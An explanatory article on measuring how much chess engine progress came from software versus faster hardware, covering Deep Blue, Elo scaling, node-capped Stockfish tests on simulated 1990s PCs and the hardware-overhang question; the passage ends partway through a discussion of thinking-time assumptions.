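# Running modern chess and Go engines on old hardware: how much progress was software, and how much was faster computers?

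## What do these experiments try to find out?

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations and scoring the positions it reaches. Engines have become far stronger since the 1980s, through both better software and much faster computers. To separate the two causes, a handful of experimenters have run recent engines at the speed of old computers, and old engines at the speed of recent ones. Most are careful amateurs who publish on internet forums without peer review, so their numbers warrant some caution.

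On 11 May 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a six-game match by 3.5 points to 2.5 against IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with hundreds of purpose-built chips. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, no computer had previously beaten a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls. Twelve years later Pocket Fritz, a program running on a phone, scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, counts this as play of championship quality. Stockfish's developers now describe their free engine as stronger than any human even on older or low-end hardware. Perhaps phones became fast enough to do what Deep Blue did, or perhaps programs became so good that they no longer needed its speed.

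The effects of hardware and software are also hard to separate in Deep Blue's history. An earlier version with 216 chess chips lost to Kasparov by 4–2 in February 1996. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the team then more than doubled the number of chips, but spent most of its time before the rematch on the part of the system that judges positions. The six games of the rematch are too few to show whether the extra chips or the work on judging positions made the difference.

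Deep Blue, the 1997 machine, had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chess chips, each of which examined 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. In match searches longer than a minute, the whole system averaged 126 million positions per second. Its sustained peak was 330 million. IBM's figure of 200 million is closer to its speed in quiet positions. For comparison, an ordinary computer of the time had a 300 MHz Pentium II processor.

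### How an engine turns speed into strength

Engines of this kind use minimax search, following a design that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program tries each legal move, then each legal reply, and continues to a chosen depth, measured in plies. One ply is a single move by one player. At the end of each line of moves, the program applies an evaluation function, a formula that scores the position, usually in hundredths of a pawn. A rook counts for about 500 and a queen for 850 to 1,000, with adjustments for factors such as king safety. The program then works backwards from these scores, taking the highest available score when it is the engine's turn and the lowest when it is the opponent's, on the assumption that the opponent will also choose well.

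A score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces would be misleading, so engines keep searching past the chosen depth until the captures run out. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) cites an early measurement that found this extension as beneficial as four extra plies of ordinary search. It usually requires searching only two to four times as many positions, while four ordinary plies can require a thousand times as many. This large gain came from software alone, and programmers had it by the 1970s.

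Each position that the search visits is a node, and nodes per second is the usual measure of an engine's speed. It works well for comparing one program on two computers but badly for comparing different programs, because programmers count nodes in different ways, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Nodes per Second*. The amount of work per node also varies. ChessBase's *Engine calculation* describes engines that run very fast because they do little evaluation at each node. Deep Blue did much more. Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what one of its chess chips did for one position. A hundred million nodes therefore represent different amounts of work in Deep Blue and Stockfish.

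Speed matters because each extra ply multiplies the work of a search. A typical chess position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, so a plain minimax search does 30 to 40 times as much work for every ply it adds. Engines reduce this work by pruning, which means skipping lines that cannot matter or probably do not. The oldest method, alpha-beta pruning, works because one good reply is enough to refute a bad move. If a move loses the queen to one capture, the engine doesn't need to search the opponent's other replies. Alpha-beta gives the same answer as the full search to the same depth, and with good move ordering it cuts the growth to a factor of about 6 per ply.

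Later methods shorten the search but can overlook something. With late move reductions, the engine searches the most promising few moves to full depth and the rest less deeply. With null-move pruning, it lets one side pass, and if that side still stands well after the opponent has moved twice in a row, the engine cuts the line short. Regan credits these methods with much of the software gain and reports that reductions can bring the growth per ply below 2.

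A faster computer adds more depth to a search that follows fewer moves at each position. If work grows by a factor *b* with each ply, a search of *N* nodes reaches a depth of roughly log *N* / log *b*. A computer a thousand times faster adds slightly less than four plies at *b* = 6 and about ten at *b* = 2. These plies are not of equal quality, because the engine with *b* = 2 skips most of the side lines, but the same hardware plainly has different effects on different programs. Progress is therefore awkward to split between software and hardware, even without any difficulty in measuring it.

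Deep Blue searched in the older style. In three minutes it searched every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies and followed some forcing sequences to about 40. It did not use null-move pruning, although the method had already been published and Campbell, a member of the team, had co-written a study of it in 1990. The team wanted to guard against simple oversights and thought the early evidence for the method was too weak. Four years after the match, Campbell and colleagues acknowledged that pruning might have improved the search significantly.

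### Reading the Elo scale

The experiments report strength in Elo points, the rating system that chess federations use for human players. A rating means something only in relation to other ratings. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the share of the points that the stronger player should expect is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and the expected score is 1/1.56, or 64%. For 400 points it is 1/1.1, or 91%, which is ten points out of every eleven. For 1,000 points it is 99.7%, and the weaker player can expect to collect one point in about 317 games.

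In a match between players 1,000 rating points apart, a few lucky draws can greatly shift the estimated gap, so it is safer to measure large gaps in steps, through opponents of intermediate strength. Human ratings run from around 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Kasparov's peak was 2851.

Placing engines on that human scale is harder than comparing them with one another. Games between computers do not count toward human ratings, and Regan estimates that notable matches between humans and computers under standard tournament conditions total only in the low hundreds of games over 40 years. When an experimenter reports that an engine on an old computer would have played "at 2850", the rating gap to another engine may therefore be reliable, but the comparison with Kasparov is much less certain.

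Experimenters also use the Elo scale to measure how much speed adds to an engine's strength. Around 1980, Ken Thompson played versions of his chess machine Belle against each other at different search depths and found that each extra ply added about 200 points. A follow-up with Joe Condon found that the gain per ply shrank beyond depth 7. Later experimenters more often quote Elo per doubling, the number of points an engine gains when its thinking time or its machine's speed doubles.

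### Four cases

Historical results come almost entirely from old engines on old machines and new engines on new machines, so even careful records can fail to separate the effects of software and hardware. For example, the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has published a rating list since the 1980s, and its top rating jumped in 2008 by about four years' worth of ordinary progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes the jump to two changes that happened together. The association moved some of its programs to a much faster computer, and a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, jumped at around the same time, so the new engine accounts for part of the rise and the new computer apparently accounts for the rest.

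A full experiment would fill in the two missing cases as well.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Old engine** | What people of the earlier period actually had | What faster computers would have brought if programming had stood still |
| **New engine** | What better programs would have brought if computers had stood still | What people have now |

Each comparison answers a different historical question. Comparing the two engines on the old machine tests whether a desktop computer could have beaten Kasparov in 1997. Running the old engine on both machines tests whether faster chips alone would have made the programs of 1997 unbeatable. Comparing the two engines on the new machine shows how much a player today gains from the intervening years of programming. Running the new engine on both machines shows how much its strength depends on modern hardware.

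The share of progress credited to software can depend on whether the program or the computer is changed first. In an invented example, the old engine is rated 2500 on the old machine and 2800 on the new one, while the new engine is rated 2900 on the old machine and 3500 on the new one. The total gain is 1,000 points. Software accounts for 400 of them if the program is changed first and 700 if the computer is changed first. The four ratings give no reason to prefer either order, and published estimates of the software share disagree.

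Another kind of experiment pits a new engine on slow hardware against an old engine on fast hardware. Regan cites a 2014 match in which a then-current engine on a smartphone soundly beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times as fast. For that pair of engines, ten years of software progress was worth more than a fiftyfold increase in hardware speed, but a single match can't show how much more.

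In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring how much computing old and new engines need to reach the same level of play, and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing test. In one match, the old engine plays on its native hardware while the experimenter reduces the new engine's computing until the two are level. In the other, the new engine plays on its native hardware while the experimenter increases the old engine's computing until it catches up. The ratio of the old engine's computing to the new engine's, once they are level, is the compute saving. Software teams sometimes report their progress this way. The Stockfish developers, for example, estimate that version 17 analyses games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality.

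Christiano wanted both matches because programmers write for the computers they expect people to use, so a modern engine may owe part of its lead to being well suited to large amounts of computing. The match at the old machine's level measures improvement on the problem the old programmers were trying to solve. It may understate what software could do there, since hardly anyone still works on making engines strong at 1990s speeds. The match at the modern level measures that improvement together with the adaptation to bigger computers. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Michael Hippke, who had already tested a modern engine at old speeds, laid out the four cases with 1997 and 2021 as the dates. He found no example of an old engine on modern hardware on the rating list he searched, so he tested that case in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*.

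### Ideas or computing power?

Hippke's earlier post, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), takes its title from a term in AI forecasting. A hardware overhang exists when the available machines could do much more with programs that nobody has written yet. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term more narrowly, for cases where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does, so that many more systems could immediately follow the first. In the opposite case, the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so the first systems stay rare.

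If a better program could have beaten Kasparov on a computer that people already had at home, chess in 1997 had a large overhang that nobody had noticed, even though Deep Blue looks like a clear example of a rare and expensive first system. Hippke estimates that Stockfish would have played at Kasparov's level on a desktop processor from 1994, which suggests that there was such an overhang.

Researchers were arguing about this before the match. In 1990 Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from extensive self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The same year, Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues projected that a search of 14 or 15 plies, with extensions, would reach a rating of 3400. Murray Campbell co-wrote both papers. Deep Blue later combined enormous speed with an evaluation function of about 8,000 features,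 and Regan places the outcome between the two forecasts.

The experiments use modern engines, which neither side of that argument had, to investigate whether a milestone such as the 1997 match was held up by a lack of ideas or a lack of computing power. A strong result for a modern engine at 1990s speed would show that the old machine had enough power to run a champion, but not whether anyone at the time could have made one. Engine developers now set the weights in their evaluation functions through massive automated testing. If a program evaluates positions well because of millions of test games on modern computers, some of what looks like a better idea is the result of that earlier computing. Christiano asked experimenters to exclude, or at least measure, any knowledge that took more computing to produce than the older programmers had available.

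## How is an old computer imitated?

On a single processor core, a chess engine performs the same search on any computer, and only the speed differs. *Computer Chess Benchmark List*, an online collection of engine speeds, relies on this. Contributors run Stockfish 9's built-in benchmark and check that it visited exactly 81,858,477 nodes, whatever their processor. An experimenter who knows how many nodes a Pentium would have searched in the time allowed can therefore find out how Stockfish would play on it by stopping a modern computer after the same number.

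Besides capping nodes, experimenters cut the engine's thinking time, emulate the old hardware in software, or run the engine on a real machine from the period.

### Slowing the engine down

A node cap can apply to each move or to a whole game. For *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke varied the total for a game. In a 2010 forum thread, *harware vs software advances*, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, planned a version that keeps more of the engine's normal behaviour. Crafty would calculate how many seconds to spend on a move as usual, multiply them by 22,000 nodes per second, roughly its speed on a 90 MHz Pentium, and stop after that many nodes. This would let it spend longer on difficult moves, which a flat cap per move rules out. Node caps give repeatable results that don't depend on what else the computer is doing. But a cap is only as accurate as the speed figure used to set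 it, and it doesn't imitate the old machine's small memory.

Time odds are simpler because they work with any engine that can play by a clock. In October 2016 a forum member called Vinvin asked in *[Oldies] What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?* how fast and how strong Stockfish would be on a 33 MHz 486, a common PC processor of the early 1990s. Another member, MikeB, roughly estimated that it would run 2,400 times slower than on a modern core, and modified Stockfish to use 1/2,400 of its normal time.

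The method stops working well when the thinking time becomes very short. MikeB later added a throttle that could halve the thinking time up to 20 times. In games of three minutes plus three seconds a move, he saw almost no difference between 18, 19 and 20 halvings, though the differences returned in longer games. Eighteen halvings reduce a few seconds to a few tens of microseconds, where the program's fixed overheads probably matter more than the search.

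An emulator reproduces an old processor in software, so the original chess program runs unaltered, bugs included. MikeB used emulated versions of two dedicated chess computers, the Mephisto Dallas and the MM 5, as opponents for his slowed Stockfish. In Hyatt's thread, Matthew Hull suggested putting the 1990s programs Rebel and Genius on modern hardware with DOSEMU, which runs old PC software. Unless the emulator keeps to the original clock rate, the old program runs as fast as the host computer allows, so someone still has to work out how fast it should run.

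Real machines avoid most of these problems, but getting a recent engine to run on them is hard. In April 2017 a forum member, hammerklavier, announced in *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* that he had managed it after more than two years of failed attempts and a final eight-hour session. Only Stockfish 6 worked. Another member, bnemias, explained that later versions use a newer C++ standard, which the old compilers don't support.

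On a 33 MHz 486, hammerklavier measured about 500 nodes per second, rising to 1,000 after three minutes. A 133 MHz AMD 5x86, a fast relative of the 486, reached 1,400 to 2,000, and a 75 MHz Pentium reached 6,200 to 7,400. Measuring playing strength on these machines would take far longer than measuring speed. A game of 40 moves a side at three minutes a move lasts four hours, so a thousand games would take two computers more than five months.

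### From a processor to a number of nodes

The node budget for a move is the engine's speed on the old processor multiplied by the thinking time. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke collected four Stockfish speeds for processors that cost less than $1,000. At three minutes a move, roughly the tournament pace of 1997, they give these budgets:

| Processor | Year | Nodes per second | Nodes in three minutes | Time for the same search at 7.8 million nodes per second |
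|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386DX, 33 MHz | 1989 | 1,000 | 0.18 million | 0.02 seconds |
| Pentium, 75 MHz | 1995 | 6,200 | 1.1 million | 0.14 seconds |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz | 1999 | 127,000 | 23 million | 2.9 seconds |
| AMD 5950X | 2021 | 71,485,000 | 12.9 billion | 27 minutes |

The last column uses Hippke's round figure for a four-core computer from 2020. That computer can reproduce a Pentium 75's tournament move in a seventh of a second, which makes the method attractive. The old budgets are also not unusual for a modern engine. Another forum member, Eelco de Groot, pointed out to hammerklavier in 2016 that about 180,000 nodes a move is close to what Stockfish gets in its developers' fastest test games, which allow each side ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move.

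Hippke lists all four speeds as Stockfish 8 benchmarks, but the figures for the 386 and the Pentium 75 are probably from Stockfish 6. They match those of hammerklavier, who could only run that version. Hippke says the figures for machines from before 2000 could be off by "a factor of a few".

The 486 shows how such errors arise. Before anyone had run Stockfish on a real one, forum members estimated its speed from other chips. bnemias reported 5,000 nodes per second for Stockfish 6 on a 150 MHz chip of another design, which he considered very close to a 50 MHz 486. Hammerklavier had measured 6,000 on a Pentium with its cache switched off, which he likened to a 66 MHz 486. Scaled down to 33 MHz, both figures imply about 3,000. The real 33 MHz machine reached 1,000 in hammerklavier's first report and about 2,000 in a later summary of his screenshots. Even the 133 MHz AMD chip did not exceed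 2,000. The software may explain part of the shortfall, because hammerklavier ran a 386 build on these machines and found his Pentium build much faster.

A threefold error in speed is about 1.6 doublings. Forum members usually quote 70 Elo per doubling, and at that rate the rating would be off by about 110 points. The error would be larger at low speeds, where each doubling adds more Elo.

General measures of processor speed are even less reliable. In 2020 Hippke converted nodes into MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and MIPS into calendar years. He put the error in his compute estimates at perhaps 20% and certainly under 50%, but it appears larger from figures he later gave a reader. A 150 MHz Pentium searched about 20 nodes per second for each nominal MIPS and an AMD Ryzen 1800 about 47, so comparing the two by MIPS overstates the Pentium's relative speed at chess by more than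 a factor of two. When he switched to measured Stockfish speeds in 2021, his estimate of the engine's lead over the PC programs of the 1990s shrank from about 15 years to about 10.

*Computer Chess Benchmark List* found a similar mismatch on newer chips. From a 2009 Intel processor to a 2014 one, the score on PassMark, a general benchmark, rose by 82%, while Stockfish's speed on one core rose by only 17%.

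### From games to a rating

To find the rating an engine reaches on a given node budget, it has to play games, and the results have to be compared with a known rating. Hippke took his known rating from CCRL, a list that volunteers compile from many games played under fixed conditions. CCRL rated Stockfish 8 at 3302 on a 2.4 GHz Athlon at 40 moves in 15 minutes. That allows 22.5 seconds a move, in which the Athlon, at 777,000 nodes per second, searches 17.5 million nodes. A computer ten times as fast can do the same search in a tenth of the time, so it needs 90 seconds for 40 moves.

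He then used cutechess-cli, a standard program for running engine matches, to play Stockfish 8 with 90 seconds against itself with 45, and kept halving the time until he had twelve steps. The lowest step is 4,300 nodes a move. The Pentium 75's budget falls almost exactly on the fourth halving, and the 386's falls between the sixth and seventh.

To convert a match score into an Elo gap, the experimenter turns the usual formula around. If the stronger side takes a share *s* of the points, the gap is

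*d* = 400 × log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*))

*Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project's wiki, includes a match in which Stockfish on eight processor cores played Stockfish on one. The eight-core side won 476 games, lost 3 and drew 521. It scored 73.65%, which corresponds to a gap of 179 Elo points.

That gap has a margin of error of 14 points either way. Between closely matched engines, the 95% margin is approximately

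680 × √((1 − *D*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of games and *D* the share of draws. Draws help, because they make the results less scattered. If half the games are drawn, 100 games give a margin of 48 points, 1,000 games give 15, and it takes over 9,000 to get down to 5. MikeB's trial of his slowed Stockfish consisted of 40 games against an older engine, Zappa 1.1, and his margin was 90 points. Hippke recommends at least 100 games, which is enough to show that one engine is much stronger than another but not to measure a small gain. The first step of his own ladder was a loss of 14 points over 100 games. Even if four games in five were drawn, the margin would be 30, so the match can't exclude a loss of zero.

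Errors also accumulate down a ladder. If each of twelve steps has an independent margin of 20 points, the bottom rating has a margin of about 70. Hippke raised the number of games to 1,000 for the lower half, but the losses still varied widely, from 53 points at the seventh halving to 175 at the eighth and 86 at the ninth. Chance alone doesn't easily explain such large differences. By the eighth halving each move lasted about a hundredth of a second on his computer, so timing overheads like those that disrupted MikeB's throttle may have contributed.

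Very uneven matches cause a different problem, because when one engine wins every game, the result only sets a lower limit on the gap in strength. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke played 1,000 games between Stockfish and Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, and Stockfish won them all. With no draws in 1,000 games, the true rate of draws is probably below 0.3%, which puts the gap above roughly 1,130 points.

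### When an engine plays itself

Hippke's ladder has a more systematic weakness, because Stockfish 8 plays itself at every step. Matches between versions of one engine tend to show larger rating gaps than matches against a varied field. In the Stockfish project's own tests, version 13, from 2021, was 631 Elo stronger than version 3, from 2013. On the CCRL rating list, where both played many other engines, the gap was 379 Elo.

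The discrepancy probably arises because related versions evaluate positions in much the same way, so the better one exploits exactly the mistakes that the weaker one makes. An unrelated engine has other strengths and weaknesses, which obscure the difference. Some of the discrepancy may have nothing to do with self-play, since the two sets of games probably also differed in openings and time limits.

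If the same inflation affects the ladder, it exaggerates how much Stockfish's rating falls as its computing is cut, and the engine is stronger at 1990s speeds than its ladder rating implies. If the inflation is in the same proportion as for Stockfish 3 and 13, an apparent fall of 500 points would be a real fall of about 300. Nobody knows whether the proportion is the same when comparing speeds instead of versions. Games against other engines of intermediate strength partly correct for the inflation, and Hippke included a series of older engines in his 2020 tests for this purpose.

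The starting positions also affect the measured gap between engines. Test games usually begin from a prepared set of openings, so that the engines don't repeat the same game. *Useful data* compares Stockfish versions 7 to 15 using three such sets. The gap between the oldest and newest versions was 555 points with one set, 628 with another and 661 with the third.

The choice of openings affects a compute saving less than it affects a rating gap. In games of ten seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move, Stockfish 17 was 165 rating points stronger than Stockfish 14 with one set of openings and 108 points stronger with another. Interpolating between the matches, version 14 needed about 6.5 times as much time to draw level with the first set and about 5.3 times as much with the second. This is a good reason to compare programs from different decades by compute saving rather than by rating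 gap.

### Memory, word size and processor cores

A node budget doesn't limit how much memory an engine uses. Engines keep a hash table, a store of positions they have already searched, so that they don't search a position again when a different order of moves leads to it. In his 2020 tests, Hippke kept the memory constant at 1 GB, which he admitted was almost unheard of on a 486. In the 2017 tests on real machines, hammerklavier gave Stockfish 16 MB for the table on the 486s and the Pentium, and 4 MB on the 386. Even these amounts were generous. On a later page of *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, Vinvin recalled that a typical 486 had only 4 to 8 MB of memory altogether.

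The size of the hash table nevertheless has only a modest effect on strength. The Stockfish developers measured it for version 15.1 in games of one minute a side plus 0.6 seconds a move. At a million nodes per second, that allows around two million nodes a move, about twice the budget of the Pentium 75. Cutting the table from 64 MB to 16 MB made no measurable difference, but the engine lost about 22 points at 4 MB and about 48 at 1 MB. In games four times as long, the table filled up sooner, and a 1 MB table lost 95 points compared with 256 MB. Slower machines fill the table more slowly, so the loss should be smaller for a 386 or 486 than for the Pentium. Hippke's use of an unrealistic 1 GB table therefore probably inflates his ratings by a few tens of points at most. Stockfish 12 and later versions, however, would not have fitted into a typical 486's memory at all, because their neural network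 takes up about 20 MB.

Word size can affect speed more. Many engines represent the board with bitboards, which use one bit for each of the 64 squares. A 64-bit processor handles a bitboard in one operation, while a 32-bit processor of the 1990s needed at least two. Crafty used bitboards from the start, and Don Dailey, the programmer of the engine Komodo, objected when Hyatt compared its speed on old and new chips. Dailey thought running 64-bit bitboards on a 32-bit chip accounted for a factor of about 1.5 in speed, and was prepared to allow 2. Both figures are estimates, not measurements. A speed recorded on the real 32-bit chip already includes this penalty and needs no further correction for it.

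Builds of Stockfish that use newer processor instructions won't start on an old chip, so the experimenter has to compile a version without them, and the benchmark then includes any resulting loss of speed. None of the tests measures this loss separately. Hippke guesses that an engine running unchanged on old hardware wastes "a factor of a few" compared with one adapted to it.

Adding up the nodes searched by all of a modern computer's cores overstates its speed, because cores that search in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The AMD 5950X's 71 million nodes per second is the total for its 16 cores, whereas single cores in *Computer Chess Benchmark List* search between 1.4 and 2.7 million. In the Stockfish tests, using eight cores gained 179 points, while eight times as much thinking time gained 218. If every doubling is worth the same, the eight cores were equivalent to one core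 about 5.5 times as fast. With 64 cores and a moderate node budget, Stockfish needed about twice as many nodes to play as well as it did on a single core. Dailey objected to Hyatt's speed figures for the same reason, since they came from an eight-core machine. He proposed counting only four cores, and noted that Crafty gained only about 100 points on the rating lists by going from one core to four.

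### Books, endgame tables and the opponent's time

Tournament programs also have aids that depend little on processor speed, such as their own opening books, which let them play prepared moves without searching. Hippke considers the effect of these books small and suspects it has shrunk as engines have improved, but gives no figure.

Endgame tables contain the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. Hippke estimates that the largest modern set, which covers seven pieces and takes up 140 terabytes, adds about 50 Elo. The Stockfish developers tested the much smaller six-piece set in very fast games with the tables in memory, and found that it added 16 Elo to Stockfish 8 and only 3 to Stockfish 15.

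Pondering means thinking during the opponent's turn, assuming the opponent will play the expected move. Hippke estimates that engines guess this move correctly about 60% of the time, and that pondering helps about as much as having 30% more time. That is 0.38 of a doubling in thinking time, which adds about 27 Elo points when a full doubling adds 70. In his 2021 matches between old and new versions of Stockfish, he left pondering, opening books and endgame tables off for both sides.

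## How strong would Stockfish have been on a 1990s PC?

Hippke's estimate that Stockfish would have matched Kasparov on a 1994 home computer comes from tests he ran in 2019 and published in August 2020 as *Measuring hardware overhang*. He simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8 played slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older engines. He then converted the node budgets (limits on how many positions an engine could search) to processor speeds in MIPS, and matched those speeds to years.

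On a computer from 2019, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. At the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II, an ordinary PC of 1997, its rating was still about 3,000. It fell to 2,850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS, slightly below the 70 MIPS of a 100 MHz 486. Stockfish's lead over the programs of the day peaked at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing. The lead was smaller around 2000. A reader concluded from the graph that Stockfish could match the engines of that time with about 30 times less computing, and Hippke agreed.

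Stockfish 8 came out in 2016, though Hippke later described it as the strongest engine of 2020. By August 2020, version 11 was about 150 points stronger at modern speeds. His results therefore show what 2016 software could do on old machines.

### The 2021 ladder

In July 2021 Hippke repeated the exercise in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, this time setting out each step so that others could reproduce it. The result was the ladder of twelve halvings, which starts from a rating of 3302. Under the post, Hippke added a similar ladder for another engine, Houdini 3, which Kai Laskos had posted in the forum thread *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*. Laskos capped the number of nodes directly and played between 1,000 and 5,000 games at each step.

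| Nodes per move, before and after doubling (approximate) | Elo gained by Stockfish 8 | Elo gained by Houdini 3 | Houdini games drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | not tested | 303 | 16% |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 335 | 280 | 18% |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 201 | 237 | 23% |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 277 | 208 | 27% |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 86 | 179 | 33% |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 175 | 156 | 38% |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 53 | 136 | 43% |
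| 256,000 to 512,000 | 67 | 134 | 47% |
| 0.5 to 1 million | 108 | 115 | 51% |
| 1 to 2 million | 35 | 93 | 57% |
| 2 to 4 million | 28 | 79 | 61% |
| 4 to 8 million | 20 | 78 | 64% |
| 8 to 16 million | 14 | – | – |

Houdini and Stockfish both gain far more strength from doubling the node count when it is low than when it is high. Houdini's gains shrink steadily, while Stockfish's vary irregularly and become very small above a million nodes. Hippke attributed this difference to the engines themselves.

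Other tests of Stockfish gave results closer to the Houdini column. In *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move*, Feh (2020) reported that a 2019 version gained 180 points between 130,000 and 260,000 nodes a move and 130 more by 520,000. Hippke's version gained only 120 points over almost the same two doublings. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), a copy of test data from the Stockfish project, lists a 1% increase in speed as worth 2.1 Elo in games of ten seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move, and 1.43 Elo in games six times as long. Since 1% is about a seventieth of a doubling, these gains equal roughly 145 and 100 Elo per doubling.

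Timing overheads at very short thinking times may have reduced the measured differences in strength between the steps of Hippke's ladder. His published command leaves Stockfish's time settings at their defaults. If an engine has a minimum thinking time or keeps a few milliseconds in reserve, halving the time on its clock doesn't exactly halve the time it spends thinking.

### Why each doubling adds less

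Thompson was the first to measure this curve, by playing versions of Belle against each other. According to a history by Monty Newborn, which a reader quotes under Hippke's 2021 post, he ran these matches in the late 1970s in series of 20 games. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, a gap of about 240 Elo, and the four-ply version scored 5.5 against the five-ply version, a gap of about 170. He then played every pairing of depths from four to nine plies and found that the gains from deeper search shrank above a rating of about 2000. With only 20 games in a series, each gap could easily be wrong by 100 points.

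In a 2005 interview, Thompson remembered the gain as 100 points per doubling of speed. He had calculated at the time that a program searching 12 or 13 plies would be world class. Deep Blue later averaged 12.2 plies. Thompson's 100-point figure may be too high because Belle was playing itself. Nerici (2003) raised this possibility in *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, when forum members noticed that the Swedish rating list implied a much smaller gain.

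Draws explain part of the decline. In Houdini's games they rose from 16% at the bottom of the ladder to 64% at the top, and every draw pulls the score toward 50%. But the faster side also became less dominant in decisive games, winning 11 for every loss at the bottom and only about four at the top.

The rest is due to depth. Each doubling adds about the same fraction of a ply, which matters more to a four-ply search than to a twenty-ply one. Robert Hyatt, Crafty's author, replied to Laskos that these returns keep diminishing but don't reach zero at any practical speed. In one of the few journal articles on the question, Hyatt and Newborn (1997) had run Crafty on 347 positions and concluded that deeper search would continue to bring significant improvement.

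Laskos found a rule of thumb for Houdini:

Elo gained from a doubling ≈ 18,100 / (ln *N*)²

where *N* is the number of nodes per move. At 4.1 million nodes the rule gives 78 points, against 79 in his games. At 4,000 it gives 263, against 303. By his more detailed fit, a doubling is worth about 70 points on CCRL's hardware at 40 moves in four minutes, and about 45 at 40 moves in two hours. The usual forum figure of 70 Elo per doubling therefore suits fast games on a modern computer. At the node budgets of early-1990s PCs, a doubling was worth roughly twice as much.

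The fit also implies a maximum rating, because the gains shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Laskos put perfect play at about 4,870 on the CCRL scale. Another forum member, Ajedrecista, added up the gains from the simpler rule and got between 4,540 and 4,590. Both formulas fit the measured range reasonably well, but their limits differ by about 300 points, so neither is a reliable guide to the maximum.

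Hippke described the relationship differently in 2020. Having noted that his graph had a logarithmic scale for computing, he wrote that Elo scales approximately with the square of compute. If that were true, doubling the computing would quadruple the rating. A straight line on such a graph means

rating = *a* + *k* × log₂(computing)

so that every doubling adds the same *k* points. If *k* is 70, each doubling multiplies the odds of scoring by 10^(70/400), or about 1.5. Those odds do grow as a power of computing, with an exponent of about 0.58, but the rating doesn't. Stockfish's own line isn't straight in any case.

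At extremely low node counts, each doubling of nodes gains more than the last. Blass (2018), in *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, found that Stockfish gained only 40 points from 100 to 200 nodes a move but 286 from 3,125 to 6,250. Laskos replied that Stockfish's node limit could be off by about 1,000 nodes, which makes the lower figure meaningless, and repeated the test with Critter 1.6, an engine that obeys the limit exactly. Critter gained 108 points from 100 to 200 nodes, 404 from 800 to 1,600 and 201 from 25,600 to 51,200. Critter therefore benefited most from extra speed at around a thousand nodes a move, well below what a 386 can search in three minutes.

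### Why the lead shrinks on slow machines

In Hippke's first graph, Stockfish's lead over the programs of the day narrows toward the era of the 386. He comments that very slow hardware can't do much with any algorithm. Pruning is one reason the lead narrows, because its savings multiply with depth. If better pruning cuts the growth in work per ply from a factor of 6 to a factor of 4, the new program does about 11 times less work over six plies and 130 times less over twelve. A machine too slow to search beyond six plies would miss most of this advantage.

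Ed Schröder, who wrote the chess program Rebel, guesses in *The future of computer chess* (2025) that today's search methods would add only about 100 Elo points to one of his programs on a still slower machine, a 5 MHz 6502. The program reached about 1950 Elo on this 8-bit chip, which was typical of 1980s home computers. He argues that at 500 to 600 nodes per second, the search is too shallow for reductions and null-move pruning to be fully effective, and that 8 KB of memory leaves almost no room for a hash table.

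Heavy pruning can even weaken an engine at shallow depths. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the engine Komodo, wrote in Feh's thread that Stockfish prunes so much that it is very weak at around five plies, and that Komodo is much stronger at that depth. In *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?* (2020), he reported that Stockfish 11 and Komodo were level in quick tests at about 15 milliseconds a move on a fast computer, where both searched between 11 and 12 plies.

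The developers also don't tune Stockfish for such shallow searches. Feh puts their target at 200,000 or more nodes a move. At tournament pace, a PC from the first half of the 1990s would reach or come close to that number, and would fall well below it only in much faster games.

### How much thinking time lies behind the dates?

Hippke's dates depend on how long the engine thinks about each move. His two posts agree on how well Stockfish 8 plays after a given amount of search, but disagree about when a PC could do that much. Under *Measuring hardware overhang*, he gave a reader the numbers behind his graph. The thirteen MIPS values from 17,476 down to 4.3 are the same numbers that appear in the 2021 ladder as thousands of nodes per move. The ratings beside them differ by at most 45 points between the two posts.

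The 2020 post in effect assumes that a computer searches a thousand nodes per move for each MIPS of speed. That search would take 21 to 50 seconds at the rate given to a reader, 20 to 47 nodes per second for each MIPS. But the stated conditions for the ratings are those of the 1997 match, which allowed about three minutes per move.

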